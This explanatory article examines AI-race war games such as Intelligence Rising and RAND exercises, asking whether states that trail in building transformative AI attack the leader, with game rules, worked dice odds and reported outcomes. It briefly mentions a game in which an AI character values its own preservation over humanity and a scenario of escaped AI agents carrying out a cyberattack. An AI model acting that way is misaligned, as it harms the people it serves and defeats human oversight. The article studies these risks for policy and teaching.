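# War games of the race to transformative AI: does the side that is behind attack the leader?

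## The question, and the games used to study it

Since 2017, researchers and policy institutes have run role-playing exercises about a race between states and companies to build the most advanced artificial intelligence. Small teams play contenders such as the United States government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. They negotiate, spend their resources and choose what to do, and a facilitator tells them the results. The exercises descend from military war games, and people in the field use "war game", "simulation game" and "tabletop exercise" more or less interchangeably. Researchers use them to study whether a state will use force to stop a rival if it sees that the rival will soon deploy AI that transforms society, which nobody can yet answer from experience.

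No state has deployed AI of that kind, and no government has had to choose between accepting defeat and trying to prevent it when a rival was weeks from success. The finishing line is also in dispute, because people do not agree on what artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, as Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues observed in *Infinite Potential* (2025), a report from the American research organisation RAND. Roughly, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks.

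Scholars therefore have to rely on indirect evidence. They can reason from theories of war, study past attacks on a rival's weapons programme, or put people in the position of the government that is losing the race and observe what they choose. Burdette and Demelash take the first approach in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper that lists the variables behind preventive wars and applies them to AGI.

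Researchers study the race by watching people make choices partly because of the nature of the problem. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), the first paper on the game now called Intelligence Rising, takes its criteria for when games are useful from two older writers. Edward Parson argued in 1996 that games suit problems in which the outcome depends on how several agents react to one another, nobody knows all the available choices, and many complex organisations may have to work together. The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong had two other criteria, large changes ahead and a conflict between the people deciding. A race to transformative AI meets all five. Smith and colleagues cite the same essay by Parson and give a more practical reason. They argue that the effects of AGI are so uncertain that American policy on it will probably take shape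 in crises, which officials can at least rehearse.

Role-play also has some record as a forecasting method. Avin and colleagues cite work by Armstrong and two co-authors on forecasting how real conflicts turned out. Both experts and novices forecast badly when the researchers only asked them to imagine themselves in the other side's position. People who took on the roles and interacted came much closer to what the real parties had decided. The researchers could check these forecasts against known outcomes, which isn't possible for transformative AI.

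### What counts as transformative AI, and what counts as an attack

Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, did. The game Intelligence Rising leads up to a stronger form, which its designers call radically transformative AI, or RTAI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), the fullest account of what happened in the games, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues compare RTAI with farming and the steam engine, which led to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. They thought that the generative AI of 2024 might already be the start of the lower, transformative level. RTAI is close to what others call AGI, though the game also allows for a version made up of many specialised AI services with no single goal-driven agent among them. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk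 (CSER), which helped to develop the game, defines RTAI on its *Intelligence Rising* page as AI that causes practically irreversible change, affecting most important parts of life and radically altering how people measure progress and well-being.

These definitions cover how much society changes but not who gains from the change, which a rival government will care about most. It will fear another state gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all the others. If several states got RTAI at about the same time, it might transform every country and still leave the balance of power roughly where it was. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think it more likely that the first state to have it would gain a decisive advantage, or that others would believe it would.

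Strategists distinguish two reasons for striking first. A state launches a pre-emptive attack when it believes it is about to be attacked, and a preventive attack when it would rather fight a rival now than after that rival has become much stronger. An attack on a project that is about to deploy RTAI is preventive even if it comes in the final week, because it responds to an imminent shift in power rather than an imminent assault. The distinction is less clear if the trailing government expects the leader to use the new system against it on the day it is deployed. Burdette and Demelash treat the question as one of preventive war. They ask whether states would be tempted to go to war to deny a rival the advantages of AGI, or to secure those advantages for themselves. Only the first temptation involves the trailing side trying to stop the leader.

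It is also unclear when the danger would be greatest. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects expert papers commissioned by RAND and Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania institute. The experts considered whether the worst risks lie in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI.

"Attack" needs taking apart too, because accounts of the games use it for very different acts.

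- Theft means copying a rival's algorithms or its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system. It brings the thief level and need not slow the victim at all.
- Sabotage by cyber operation does slow the victim, for example by corrupting its research or shutting down its computers, without physical force.
- A conventional strike uses missiles, bombs or troops against data centres, chip factories or the power supply. It is hard to hide and likely to kill people.
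- Nuclear use needs no explanation, except that it puts the attacker's own survival at stake.

A government might routinely do the first of these without ever seriously considering the last. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), a news report on Intelligence Rising, reported that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes resort to "military action". The corresponding entry in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' list of recurring events uses the broader word "attack", and its example is a cyber operation to halt or steal a rival's research.

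### Three kinds of war game

Gruetzemacher and colleagues sort war games by how long they take to prepare and play. The shortest are decision games, which the British used in the Second World War. The organiser describes a situation, asks participants what they would do, and questions them about their reasons. One or two hours are enough, and the games work almost as well over a video link. Usually the decisions either have no consequences inside the game or lead to ones the organiser wrote beforehand for each choice.

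In a tabletop exercise, teams act, somebody works out the results, and the next turn starts from the changed world. Intelligence Rising is one such game. It takes four to five hours, according to Axios, and its designers have never got it much below three. Full-scale war games last days, sometimes more than a week, and can take a year to plan. They model complicated interactions best, but they need many facilitators and note-takers and a great deal of experts' time.

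A game's label is not a reliable guide to its type. RAND calls its AGI games tabletop exercises, but they last two hours and the crisis in the second turn is scripted, which makes them close to decision games.

Players are meant to act as the person or organisation they represent would. In the early, free-form version of Intelligence Rising, Avin and colleagues told players to pursue their role's goals and keep real-world constraints in mind, but not to be too conservative. About one action in ten was supposed to be something the player thought had only a 10% chance of happening, because the designers wanted to explore unlikely scenarios that ordinary forecasting misses. Any count of attacks in these games has to allow for that instruction, since a player may have launched a strike because it seemed improbable.

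The facilitator briefs the players, keeps time, narrates events and leads the discussion afterwards. In most tabletop exercises, the facilitator also adjudicates, which means deciding whether an action succeeds and what it causes. If one team tries to sabotage another's data centre, for example, the facilitator may simply judge the result or may roll dice. In a matrix game, a grid helps to score the action against the resources behind it. Where players might distrust a single judge, organisers appoint a "white cell", one or more people who only adjudicate.

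Chance can shape a game early on. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon he spent playing the AI in an exercise by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. A dice roll at the start made his character value its own preservation over the good of humanity. With a different roll, the same dozen people would have faced a different crisis.

When facilitators judge freely, the outcome depends heavily on their view of how the world works. Avin and colleagues reported this problem in their own early games. They tried to correct for it by keeping up with AI research and by asking players after the game to record any rulings they disagreed with.

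A game for teaching and a game for collecting data can look identical to the players. A teacher wants players to understand the problem better, and may adjust the scenario to help them do so. The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, so that players would consider that progress might be faster than they had assumed. Real progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than the designers had foreseen. A researcher collecting data needs comparable runs and a good record of each. Smith and colleagues used a scenario in which AI agents that have escaped control carry out a cyberattack. They ran it four times with different participants and only small changes, while note-takers wrote down the discussion for later analysis.

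Data games have different purposes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues borrow a classification from the war-gaming researcher Elizabeth Bartels, who distinguishes games that draw out how experts picture a problem, games that look for new options, games that judge players against a standard, and games that vary the conditions and compare the decisions people make. Only a game of the last kind could show that being behind makes a team attack. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise mainly for teaching, according to its authors, who also consider it useful for exploring possible futures because players may attempt almost anything. RAND's Rich Girven describes the aim of its exercises as "not prediction but preparedness", and the data they collect are about the questions, capabilities and plans that officials would need in a crisis.

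### From a three-person role-play to several series

Intelligence Rising grew out of a role-play on AI strategy that Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Shahar Avin of CSER in Cambridge tried out in July 2017. The role-play had three players and, according to CSER, "did not end well". Avin developed the idea in Cambridge over the next two years with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher. Some accounts date the game from 2018, when this development was under way.

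By the end of 2019, Avin and colleagues had held more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. Players chose their own roles, which included heads of state, generals, companies, campaign groups and the United Nations. They could try any action they thought of, over four to eight turns that each covered a year or two. In one Cambridge game, three players were the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. Its story ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, China about to found a small city on Mars, and reports that somebody had built AGI. Sources within the game were between 25% and 75% confident that the AGI was safe. Players enjoyed the sessions, but Avin and colleagues found the stories too varied to show patterns.

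So they added structure at a five-day workshop in Oxford in September 2019, where a larger group turned the role-play into the first tabletop version of Intelligence Rising, with fixed teams for two states and two technology companies and set rules for AI research. A second workshop followed in February 2020, and that April the team began testing an online version because of the pandemic. In-person play resumed in 2022, with players using the online materials on their laptops and phones. Gruetzemacher prefers playing in person because, he told Axios, people online tend to lose interest or start answering email. Also in 2022, the organisers set up a charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, to look after the game.

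Others have since built their own exercises. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, starts its game when an American company has an AI that outperforms any human programmer and China has stolen a copy. The project reports more than 30 runs on its *About Us* page. In RAND's games, participants usually play senior American officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a companion to the report by Smith and colleagues, describes six runs of a scenario in which China announces a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within twelve months. Girven reported 52 runs of nine scenarios within about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page gives a total in the hundreds.

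Intelligence Rising remains the longest series, and its organisers are the source of the claim that the losing side attacks. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) first made the claim in a preprint based on three facilitators' recollections of the 43 games they had run between September 2020 and July 2024. They report that in "quite a few" of those games, the side that was behind attacked the front-runner to stop it from achieving RTAI. They believe the attackers felt justified because, without an earlier treaty protecting other states' autonomy, the leader's deployment of RTAI could look like a threat to those states' existence.

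## How Intelligence Rising is built, and where its rules allow an attack

A team in Intelligence Rising can attack a rival by naming the attack as one of its two actions for the turn, and the facilitator rolls dice to decide whether it works. The procedure is the same for other actions, such as a visa scheme for AI researchers. How often teams attack therefore depends partly on the game's design, including what else a team could do with the action and what counts as winning.

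Gruetzemacher and colleagues kept the core rules largely unchanged across the 43 games behind the organisers' claim. In 2023 they added a "policy tree" that drew on research on governing frontier AI, but they excluded the games that used it from their analysis.

### One turn

Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, originally Alphabet and Tencent. Microsoft and Baidu have also appeared, and by 2025 the options included OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to Axios. A team usually has two or three members. In the first structured version, which Avin and colleagues describe, each member had a set role: a president and a defence chief for each state, and a chief executive and a head of the AI lab for each company. The designers had tried a much wider range of roles in the earlier free-form games, but players who had no advanced AI research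 of their own and no power to regulate anyone else's found little to do and rarely changed the outcome.

Each turn covers two years and takes about half an hour. The teams first negotiate with one another, then each chooses two policy actions and decides where to put its AI researchers. A policy action can be anything the players think of, from a university scholarship to a naval blockade. The limit of two creates what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call an "attention economy", since a government that uses an action on Taiwan can't also use it on AI regulation.

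Each team commits its moves without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator resolves all the moves together and narrates the consequences, which carry over into the next turn. Teams may keep a policy action or their research secret, in which case the facilitator works out the result privately. According to the introductory slides for players, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one of a team's two actions must be public.

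According to the slides, players can expect four to six turns. CSER says the game covers ten to fourteen years, which would be five to seven turns of two years each. The American team faces an election every second turn. The facilitator rolls dice for the result, taking into account the economy, unrest over lost jobs or attempts at foreign interference.

### Scores, technology and the ways to win or lose

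Each team has four scores: hard power (military force), cyber power (the ability to hack others and keep them out), soft power (influence over opinion, talent and law) and a budget. Teams draw on these scores when the facilitator resolves their policy actions, and successful actions can raise the scores.

Teams do research using a separate resource called AI talent, which in the later game covers data and computing power as well as people. In the early rules, the facilitator rolled one die for each unit of talent a team put into a project, so a well-staffed project would probably succeed but could still fail. Avin and colleagues made talent scarce because they wanted competition for it to create an adversarial tension that would push players towards more creative solutions.

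Teams spend their talent on a technology tree, a chart of which advances depend on which. The early tree offered so many options that some players chose at random. The later one has two lanes of four levels each, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, in increasingly complex environments. Each technology unlocks things to build. On the first level of the language lane, a general language model adds a unit of talent, a text-completion product a point of budget, and automated propaganda a point of soft power. Other parts of the tree include automated vulnerability discovery and autonomous cyber weapons, so a team that does well in research can also become better armed. At level four, basic research opens the way to RTAI, either as AGI or as the set of specialised services called Comprehensive AI Services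 (CAIS).

Several of the scores give a team ways to hurt a rival's research. A team can use cyber power to steal or sabotage. The slides list "militarised action against other actors" among the uses of hard power, and a blockade of Taiwan's chip exports lowers the American teams' research capacity without an attack on any laboratory. Teams can also use traditional espionage. In one of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' examples, the Chinese government bribes employees of Western AI firms for secrets.

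A team wins if one of its four scores is three points above the next highest and stays there for a full turn, or if it safely develops AGI or CAIS. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops RTAI without enough safety work.

Global stability is a shared score out of ten. It starts at 7, and in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example it has dropped to 2 or 3 by turn four, mainly because of hostile acts between the United States and China or unaddressed harms from new AI products. The game has a prepared set of these harms, called "concerns", and teams can use actions to reduce them. By the endgame, an attack may carry a real risk of ending the game for everyone, including the attacker. The size of that risk depends on what the facilitator thinks the attack would do to the world.

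Teams can also sign treaties and break them in secret. After teams sign a treaty on AI, the facilitator may run a defection check, in which each party privately indicates whether it is complying or trying to cheat. Cheating is harder if the parties put a lot of effort into verification. Because the check is optional, relying on the same treaty may be riskier in one game than in another.

Teams can research or neglect the safety technologies in the tree, and the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether a completed RTAI is safe. In almost all games, the facilitator told the team before rolling that it could delay deployment. If two teams deploy on the same turn, each system gets its own roll, and a single unsafe system means a bad ending for everyone.

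### A worked turn: China and Tencent against Alphabet

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give a cyber operation as their example of an attack. In it, China and Tencent learn from public research or through espionage that Alphabet is pursuing RTAI, and then act together. The scores, moves and odds in the following version are illustrative.

Suppose it is turn five and global stability is 3. China and the United States each have 4 points of cyber power, and the two companies have 2 each. Alphabet has finished its level-four basic research in public, so everybody knows it could complete AGI this turn. The teams negotiate, fail to reach an agreement, and write down their moves.

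| Team | First action | Second action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Secret: cyber operation against Alphabet | Public: propose talks on RTAI | AI safety |
| Tencent | Secret: join China's operation | Public: recruit researchers through its video games | Level-four basic research |
| Alphabet | Public: open research hubs abroad | Public: lobby for state funding of AI safety | All six units of talent on AGI |
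| United States | Public: more visas for AI researchers | Public: spending to help the president's re-election | AI safety |

Alphabet and the United States have not prepared for an attack. They could have used an action to pool their cyber power in defence, but they would have had to choose to do so before they knew an attack was coming.

The facilitator starts with the cyber operation. The odds here assume that each side rolls one six-sided die per point of cyber power, that a 5 or a 6 counts as a success, as in the slides, and that the attackers need more successes than the defenders. China and Tencent roll six dice against Alphabet's two and have a 73% chance of getting through. If the Americans had pooled their scores, both sides would have rolled six dice, and the chance would have been 38%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues likewise say of their own games that pooling can cancel out the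 attacker's advantage in cyber power, but that the attack may still succeed on a lucky roll.

Alphabet then rolls for its research. If AGI needs two successes from six dice, Alphabet completes it 65% of the time when nobody interferes. If a successful operation removes half of Alphabet's talent for the turn, it has three dice left and its chance falls to 26%. Combining the attack and research rolls, the attack cuts Alphabet's chance of finishing this turn from 65% to 36%, or to 50% against a pooled defence. If Alphabet fails, Tencent gains two years to catch up, though the Americans may spend their next turn on retaliation.

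Theft would also add a second system that might be unsafe. If Alphabet finishes its system and China and Tencent steal a copy on the same turn, both blocs roll for safety. Suppose Alphabet's safety work gives it a 70% chance of a safe system. China and Tencent have a 50% chance, because they have had no time to adapt their own safety research to a system they didn't build. The chance that both systems are safe is then 35%, half the chance of a safe outcome without the theft.

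Whether China's players would still want to steal it depends on how they rate the possible endings. In this calculation, a win of their own is worth 1, a shared catastrophe is worth 0, and a safe AGI in American hands alone is worth some value *r* in between. Once Alphabet is certain to finish, doing nothing is worth 0.7*r* to them, and a successful theft is worth 0.35, because both sides win if both systems are safe. Theft is the better choice whenever *r* is below one half.

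Players get nothing for a rival's win under the victory conditions, so a player who takes them literally sets *r* at zero and should try the theft however low the odds of success. A player who thinks as a Chinese leader might, and would much rather live with American AGI than risk everyone's death, will have a higher *r* and may hold back. A credible autonomy guarantee, under which whoever gets RTAI first leaves the other states self-governing, would raise *r* further. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly rather than explicitly zero-sum, and the course of an endgame may depend largely on how far the players treat it as zero-sum.

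### Design choices that could raise or lower the rate of attack

Attacking is less risky on a turn known to be the last, because the victim has no next turn in which to retaliate. *agi development role playing game*, a variant that one player wrote up after a session of Intelligence Rising, always ends after the fifth round, so every group can plan for it. The ending of Intelligence Rising itself is less fixed, but its players know roughly how many turns to expect and can often see when a rival is about to complete RTAI and end the game. Players who are less sure that a turn is the last have more reason to fear retaliation if they attack.

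Because power scores count towards victory, teams have a reason to arm that has nothing to do with AI. A state that builds up cyber power to try to win outright can then use it late in the game, when a rival comes close to RTAI. But the rule could also reduce attacks, since a team that is losing the research race has another way to win and doesn't have to rely on stopping the leader. To win this way, a team must hold its three-point lead for a full turn, which gives the others a turn to respond. Suppose China has 7 points of cyber power and the next team has 4. One successful operation that lowers China's score by a point is enough to keep the game going. That would be an attack by a losing side on the side about to win, and RTAI might still be years away.

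Rivals can't attack a project they don't know about, so a leader that hides its research may avoid attack. But the possibility of hidden research also gives every team a reason to spy, and a team that has broken into a rival's network to spy is well placed to do damage there. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the success of a secret project often depended on who won the contest of hacking and defence.

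Secrecy also protects the attacker. Teams can often build cyber power through private actions, while a military build-up is inevitably public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found military build-ups less destabilising and suggest this difference may be why. Under the rules in the slides, each team must take one public action per turn, so it cannot hide both of its moves.

The small number of actions probably discourages attacks early in the game, when an attack uses half of what a government can do in two years, but it may encourage them in the endgame. A real government that feared a rival's project could spend those two years on gradually stronger protests, sanctions and threats, watching how the other side responded. A team in the game has only two moves, and must commit to both at once without knowing what the other teams will do. If it spends the turn on warnings, the rival may deploy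 RTAI before the team can try anything else. Teams can also threaten each other in negotiations without using an action, which somewhat reduces this problem.

The deliberately fast pace of AI progress adds to the pressure. It is useful for teaching, and it keeps the game's politics familiar, since Avin and colleagues doubted that they could run a realistic role-play set in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They say they point out the speeded-up timeline in every debrief, but by then the players have made their choices. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the best outcomes need trust built over years, followed by treaties with rigorous verification. If RTAI is five or six turns away, teams that sign a treaty on turn three have very little time to come to trust it. The designers also set up the game so that companies move faster than governments and, unless governments act early, create new problems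 that wear down global stability as the endgame approaches.

Facilitators' discretion affects all of this, and its effect is the hardest to predict. If a facilitator makes attacks difficult, or describes terrible consequences after the first one, teams will probably attack less later in the same game. Facilitators can also change the race directly by announcing a breakthrough by someone outside the four teams, which may suddenly put several teams within reach of RTAI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their three facilitators handled some decisions differently, including how safe an advanced system was and what happened when a state tried to nationalise a company.

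Rulings on nationalisation determine how easily a state and its companies can combine their strength. American players who try to take over a company face extra rolls, which represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge from the company. China can nationalise companies more easily, and in one of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' examples, taking over Baidu gives it a decisive advantage in cyber power.

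## What the trailing side did in 43 games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that the trailing side attacked the front-runner in "quite a few" games, but they give no number. They list these attacks under "bad losers" among their recurring events. In the executive summary of their 2024 preprint, which they left out of the journal version, they made the stronger claim that races "often" end with the "loser" using military action. These words can't be turned into a rate, because "quite a few" of 43 might mean eight games or twenty. The organisers also don't report how many games reached the point where a trailing side knew its rival was about to finish and could still respond.

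The games totaled almost 200 hours of play. Outside conferences, a game usually had 8 to 12 players, who came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and student groups. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance. The three facilitators recalled the games from memory, helped by notes they had written after some of them.

Their words for how often things happened differ a good deal in strength.

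| What happened | How often, in the words of Gruetzemacher and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A team stole model weights or algorithmic secrets | "one of the most common things seen in all games" |
| States raced through companies they backed | "observed in most games" |
| States raced each other directly | "a large minority of games" |
| The trailing side attacked the leader to stop RTAI | "quite a few games" |
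| Computing power was the main factor in China's moves on Taiwan | "around a third of the most recent games" |
| Somebody used nuclear weapons | "a few games" |
| The sides agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly | "the few games" |
| Military conflict improved the endgame | "never" |
| A team put off deploying RTAI because of imminent safety concerns | "no team" |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the stages of play under separate headings. The sequence from early theft to late attack is therefore a composite, and many games will not have included every part of it.

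### Early theft, and the fights over Taiwan

From early in the games, teams used cyber power to steal a rival's intellectual property or sabotage its research. Governments did this more often than companies. In the free-form games before 2020, which came before the structured version, Avin and colleagues also saw espionage, secret research, and interference with digital systems and AI hardware. Their list of what came up includes no attack on a front-runner that was about to finish, although they did not mean the list to be complete.

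In most games, teams cheated in their private actions while publicly denouncing other teams' misconduct. In one of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' examples, Microsoft signs a treaty not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities until all the safety research is done, then continues advancing it in secret.

American companies deceived their own government far more often than Chinese companies deceived theirs. The players of the Chinese government and the Chinese company usually planned their turns together at one table, unprompted, even though the facilitator had introduced them as separate teams. The American government spent its early turns trying to persuade its companies to adopt a joint strategy. Later it often formed a public-private partnership with them, in which the company tended to keep the final decision on deployment while the government kept the military force to defend the project.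 An American president could therefore end up defending a deployment that a company had decided on, and a Chinese team that won over the president could still fail to stop the deployment.

Military force usually mattered little before the endgame. The main exception was Taiwan, where factories make the chips that AI research depends on. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded the island, mainly because of computing power, and took over the factories of the chipmaker TSMC. Western AI companies then had to rely on factories elsewhere, which set them back significantly. If China restarted production, it also gained computing power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that a real seizure could do more damage than the games showed, because the games assumed that TSMC would be producing chips in Arizona by 2026 or 2027. By the time they wrote, they expected production there in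 2028, with a much smaller capacity than in Taiwan.

Even so, the paper lists Taiwan as something that often comes up "but is not determinative". Losing the chips slowed AI research without stopping it, and reduced global stability and trust. In the paper's example of a Chinese blockade, the Americans respond and global stability falls, but the two sides contain the escalation.

It is unclear whether the Taiwan games support the claim that the losing side attacks. Seizing the factories hurts an American leader, which gives a China that is behind an obvious reason to do it. But the invading team also wanted the chips for itself, and it moved when RTAI might still have been years away. Gruetzemacher and colleagues put these cases under a different heading from attacks on the front-runner, and they do not say how many games count as "most recent". The safest reading is that competition over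 AI gave players a reason to use force well before anyone was about to win.

### Discovery, rushed talks and defection

The endgame began when teams learned, from published research or by spying, that somebody was close to RTAI. A trailing side could attack, but one that was only slightly behind could also try to finish RTAI itself. After a basic breakthrough became public, several companies would put most of their researchers on RTAI at the same time, and often more than one team completed it on the final turn. The organisers do not report how often teams tried to finish instead of attacking, or did both.

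When both governments had mostly stayed out of AI development, American and other Western companies were more likely to reach RTAI first, but they often failed to address safety. This sometimes led to a violent response from China and a rapid fall in global stability.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues single out races between two American companies. Each company neglects or minimises safety to avoid losing to the other, and the Chinese government sees two hurried projects that Washington is not restraining. It then launches a kinetic (physical) attack. They say that any state might do this to a careless rival, but that it was more common for China. They say it happens when the attacking government disagrees with the leader about the value of safety measures, or when its national security concerns outweigh its concerns about safety.

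Those are different reasons to go to war. A government that expects the American system to go wrong is trying to prevent an accident that would hurt everybody, and might want to stop the project even if it were not losing. One that expects the system to work is afraid of what the Americans will do with it. Only this second motive clearly fits the idea of a side that attacks because it is losing. In the two-company case China may well have had both fears at once, and the facilitators don't say which was more common.

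Races often led to negotiations in the endgame, especially when the facilitators judged that players were portraying the Chinese or American leaders realistically. By then the teams had very little time, and they usually failed to find an arrangement that satisfied both states. When they did hurriedly draft an agreement, somebody often broke it, and the game ended with cyber or military conflict "in the closing minutes".

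Agreements made earlier were not much more reliable. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to develop RTAI jointly, the facilitator's defection checks usually found at least one team with significant research resources cheating. Such teams could gain most from cheating, since a team with no serious prospect of RTAI has little to do in secret. Rigorous audits of the laboratories might have helped, but teams rarely prioritized them.

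American elections also weakened agreements. When the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new government often dropped the previous strategy in the next turn, and other states could no longer rely on American promises. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that such changes tended to end badly for the world, though the effect depended on how players portrayed the new president. In March 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that who holds power in the United States tends to be one of the biggest variables in the game, and that he saw the same sensitivity in the real race at the time. The Chinese teams were steadier, but this may partly reflect how outsiders imagine China. Most players came from Europe and North America, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that many were less comfortable playing China than Western actors.

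### Either bloc could be the attacker

The attacker was usually a state together with a company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues name China with Tencent, and the United States with Alphabet or Microsoft, as the blocs that attacked when they were behind. Besides a Chinese operation against Alphabet, they describe the reverse case, in which Tencent works secretly on developing and deploying RTAI and the American government launches a cyberattack on the project with Microsoft's help.

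Teams from both blocs attacked, so the pattern does not depend on Western players expecting China to be the aggressor. The organisers do not say which bloc attacked more often overall. They describe China as the more frequent attacker only for kinetic attacks on careless American companies. American companies had an advantage in talent and probably led more often, which would give China more occasions to attack even if both sides were equally willing.

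### Why cyber power was the more dangerous kind

Cyber power was often decisive in the late game. Occasionally a team gained enough of it to win outright before anybody built RTAI. More often, the team with more cyber power used it to steal.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that any large gap in military or cyber power between the Chinese and American blocs was destabilising. A cyber build-up may be the worse of the two because it is secret, and the secrecy matters most late in the game. A rival that sees an army grow has several turns to match it, protest or bargain. It may learn about a hidden cyber arsenal only when the owner uses it, which in the endgame is too late to do any of those things.

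The other reason they suggest is that players saw a cyber operation as a smaller breach of the rules between states than an attack with troops or missiles. A team that would have argued at length about bombing a data centre might hack it with few qualms. They present this as the view of many of their participants. If real governments saw a last-minute cyber attack on an RTAI project as an act of war, the attacker could start a much larger conflict than it intended.

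The facilitators found it surprisingly common, late in the game, for one bloc to lead in AI research while the other led in cyber power. They don't explain why, but a team that falls behind in research has good reason to put its effort into hacking, which could let it steal the leader's work.

A theft on the final turn could erase the leader's advantage. Suppose that Alphabet and the American government have spent ten years building a lead and expect to deploy RTAI alone. After all the teams have committed their moves, the facilitator works out the results, and a Chinese operation succeeds in copying the model's weights. China now has the same system at the same time, and it is also stronger in cyber power. Alphabet still has its own copy but has lost its lead and any bargaining power that came with it. Players whose models were stolen were often surprised, because they had neglected security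 and learned only at the end that they might have lost everything they had built as a result.

After a theft like this on the last turn, some games escalated quickly, with more cyber attacks or military force. In others, the shock led the two blocs to negotiate. Sometimes no team responded, and both blocs went on to roll for the safety of their systems. A trailing side that has stolen the leader's system has less need to destroy it. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the late use of cyber power made a bad outcome for the world more likely.

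### What the fighting cost

When fighting became physical, states sent troops, used advanced autonomous weapons or, in a few games, used nuclear weapons. The organisers do not say which side used the nuclear weapons, or whether it struck first or retaliated.

Military conflict never improved an endgame. It destroyed data centres and killed or scattered researchers, and safety research was lost with them. It also gave each side a strong incentive to deploy in haste, so an attack meant to prevent a deployment could bring one forward. A government under attack cannot tell how far its enemy has got or how long its own laboratories will survive, so waiting another year to test its system seems likely to lose it both the system and the war.

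To interpret the "never" in this account, it helps to know that Gruetzemacher and colleagues judge an endgame mainly by the chance that somebody deploys RTAI safely. They do not report how often an attack stopped the leader, which was the attacker's aim. A government that believed it was about to lose its independence might accept a more dangerous world in exchange for a few more years of independence, and by that standard its attack could have succeeded. The finding is good evidence that these wars were bad for the world in the game, but it does not show whether they were irrational for the side that began them.

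Careful safety work did not protect a leader from attack. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have "frequently" seen very strong safety work come to nothing because states that were behind started a conflict to stop an adversary from locking in its dominance and values. China was probably the careful leader in some of these games, since players considered it at least as diligent about safety as the United States, and when it won the race, it had often reduced the safety risks as far as possible. Together with the two-company case, this suggests that neglecting safety can provoke an attack, but that a trailing side may also attack a careful leader. Thorough testing addresses rivals' fear of an accident, but it doesn't reduce their fear of the leader succeeding.

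The trailing side also could not count on the leader to hold back. No team accepted the facilitator's offer to delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the risks well. A trailing government that believed deployment was imminent was usually right to think that only outside interference would delay it.

In most of the games that went well, states had begun working together on safety research or regulation much earlier, or the players had paused AI development before the level of RTAI and used the time to check that it was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concede that such pauses are perhaps less realistic. Even when everyone kept an agreement, the outcome typically depended on a roll of the dice to determine whether the system was safe.

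### From players to governments

The facilitators also draw conclusions about real states from these games. They write that their concern about a race, and especially about direct military conflict over AI, has "grown significantly" through running the exercise. They expect RTAI to bring a decisive strategic advantage, real or perceived, so they fear that states that are behind could launch risky and potentially catastrophic attacks when a rival is about to deploy it.

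The games show that people who are losing and know that the end is near will sometimes attack. They can't support the argument's claim that RTAI would give its owner a decisive advantage, because the designers wrote that into the rules by making safe RTAI a way to win. A player who doubted the advantage would still have lost when a rival achieved safe RTAI.

Unless states develop safe RTAI together, in an international project like the one that built the Large Hadron Collider, the facilitators regard poor security against theft as one of the most likely triggers of a full conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. They compare the theft of a decisive AI system to Nazi Germany seizing Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two centres of the American atomic bomb project, in 1944. Germany couldn't do that because it would have had to move an army across an ocean, but a thief can copy an AI project's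 secrets from another continent. The facilitators consider such a theft plausible and arguably likely, and they describe Stuxnet, probably the most impressive state cyber attack so far, as very modest by comparison.

In the games, players with the means to steal a rival's system usually tried, and their victims were usually unprepared. The games don't show how often a real theft would succeed, because dice decided the outcome, with odds that the designers and facilitators had chosen.

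Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to show the game to people in Washington, particularly members of the Trump administration, to persuade them that states need some coordination on developing algorithms. He presented this as a matter of national security.

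## Why being behind can look like a threat to existence

A team that attacks on the last turn risks starting a war and may still fail to stop the leader. Gruetzemacher and colleagues attribute these attacks to the trailing side's belief that RTAI will give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. Without a treaty, the trailing side's independence would then depend on the leader's goodwill, so it feels justified in attacking.

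This explanation only requires the trailing side to believe in the advantage. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar view from the literature on international relations. They call it "trampling" when a state uses such an advantage to threaten another country's survival. They warn that a government that feared this might risk nuclear war to prevent it, even if the advantage is not technically possible.

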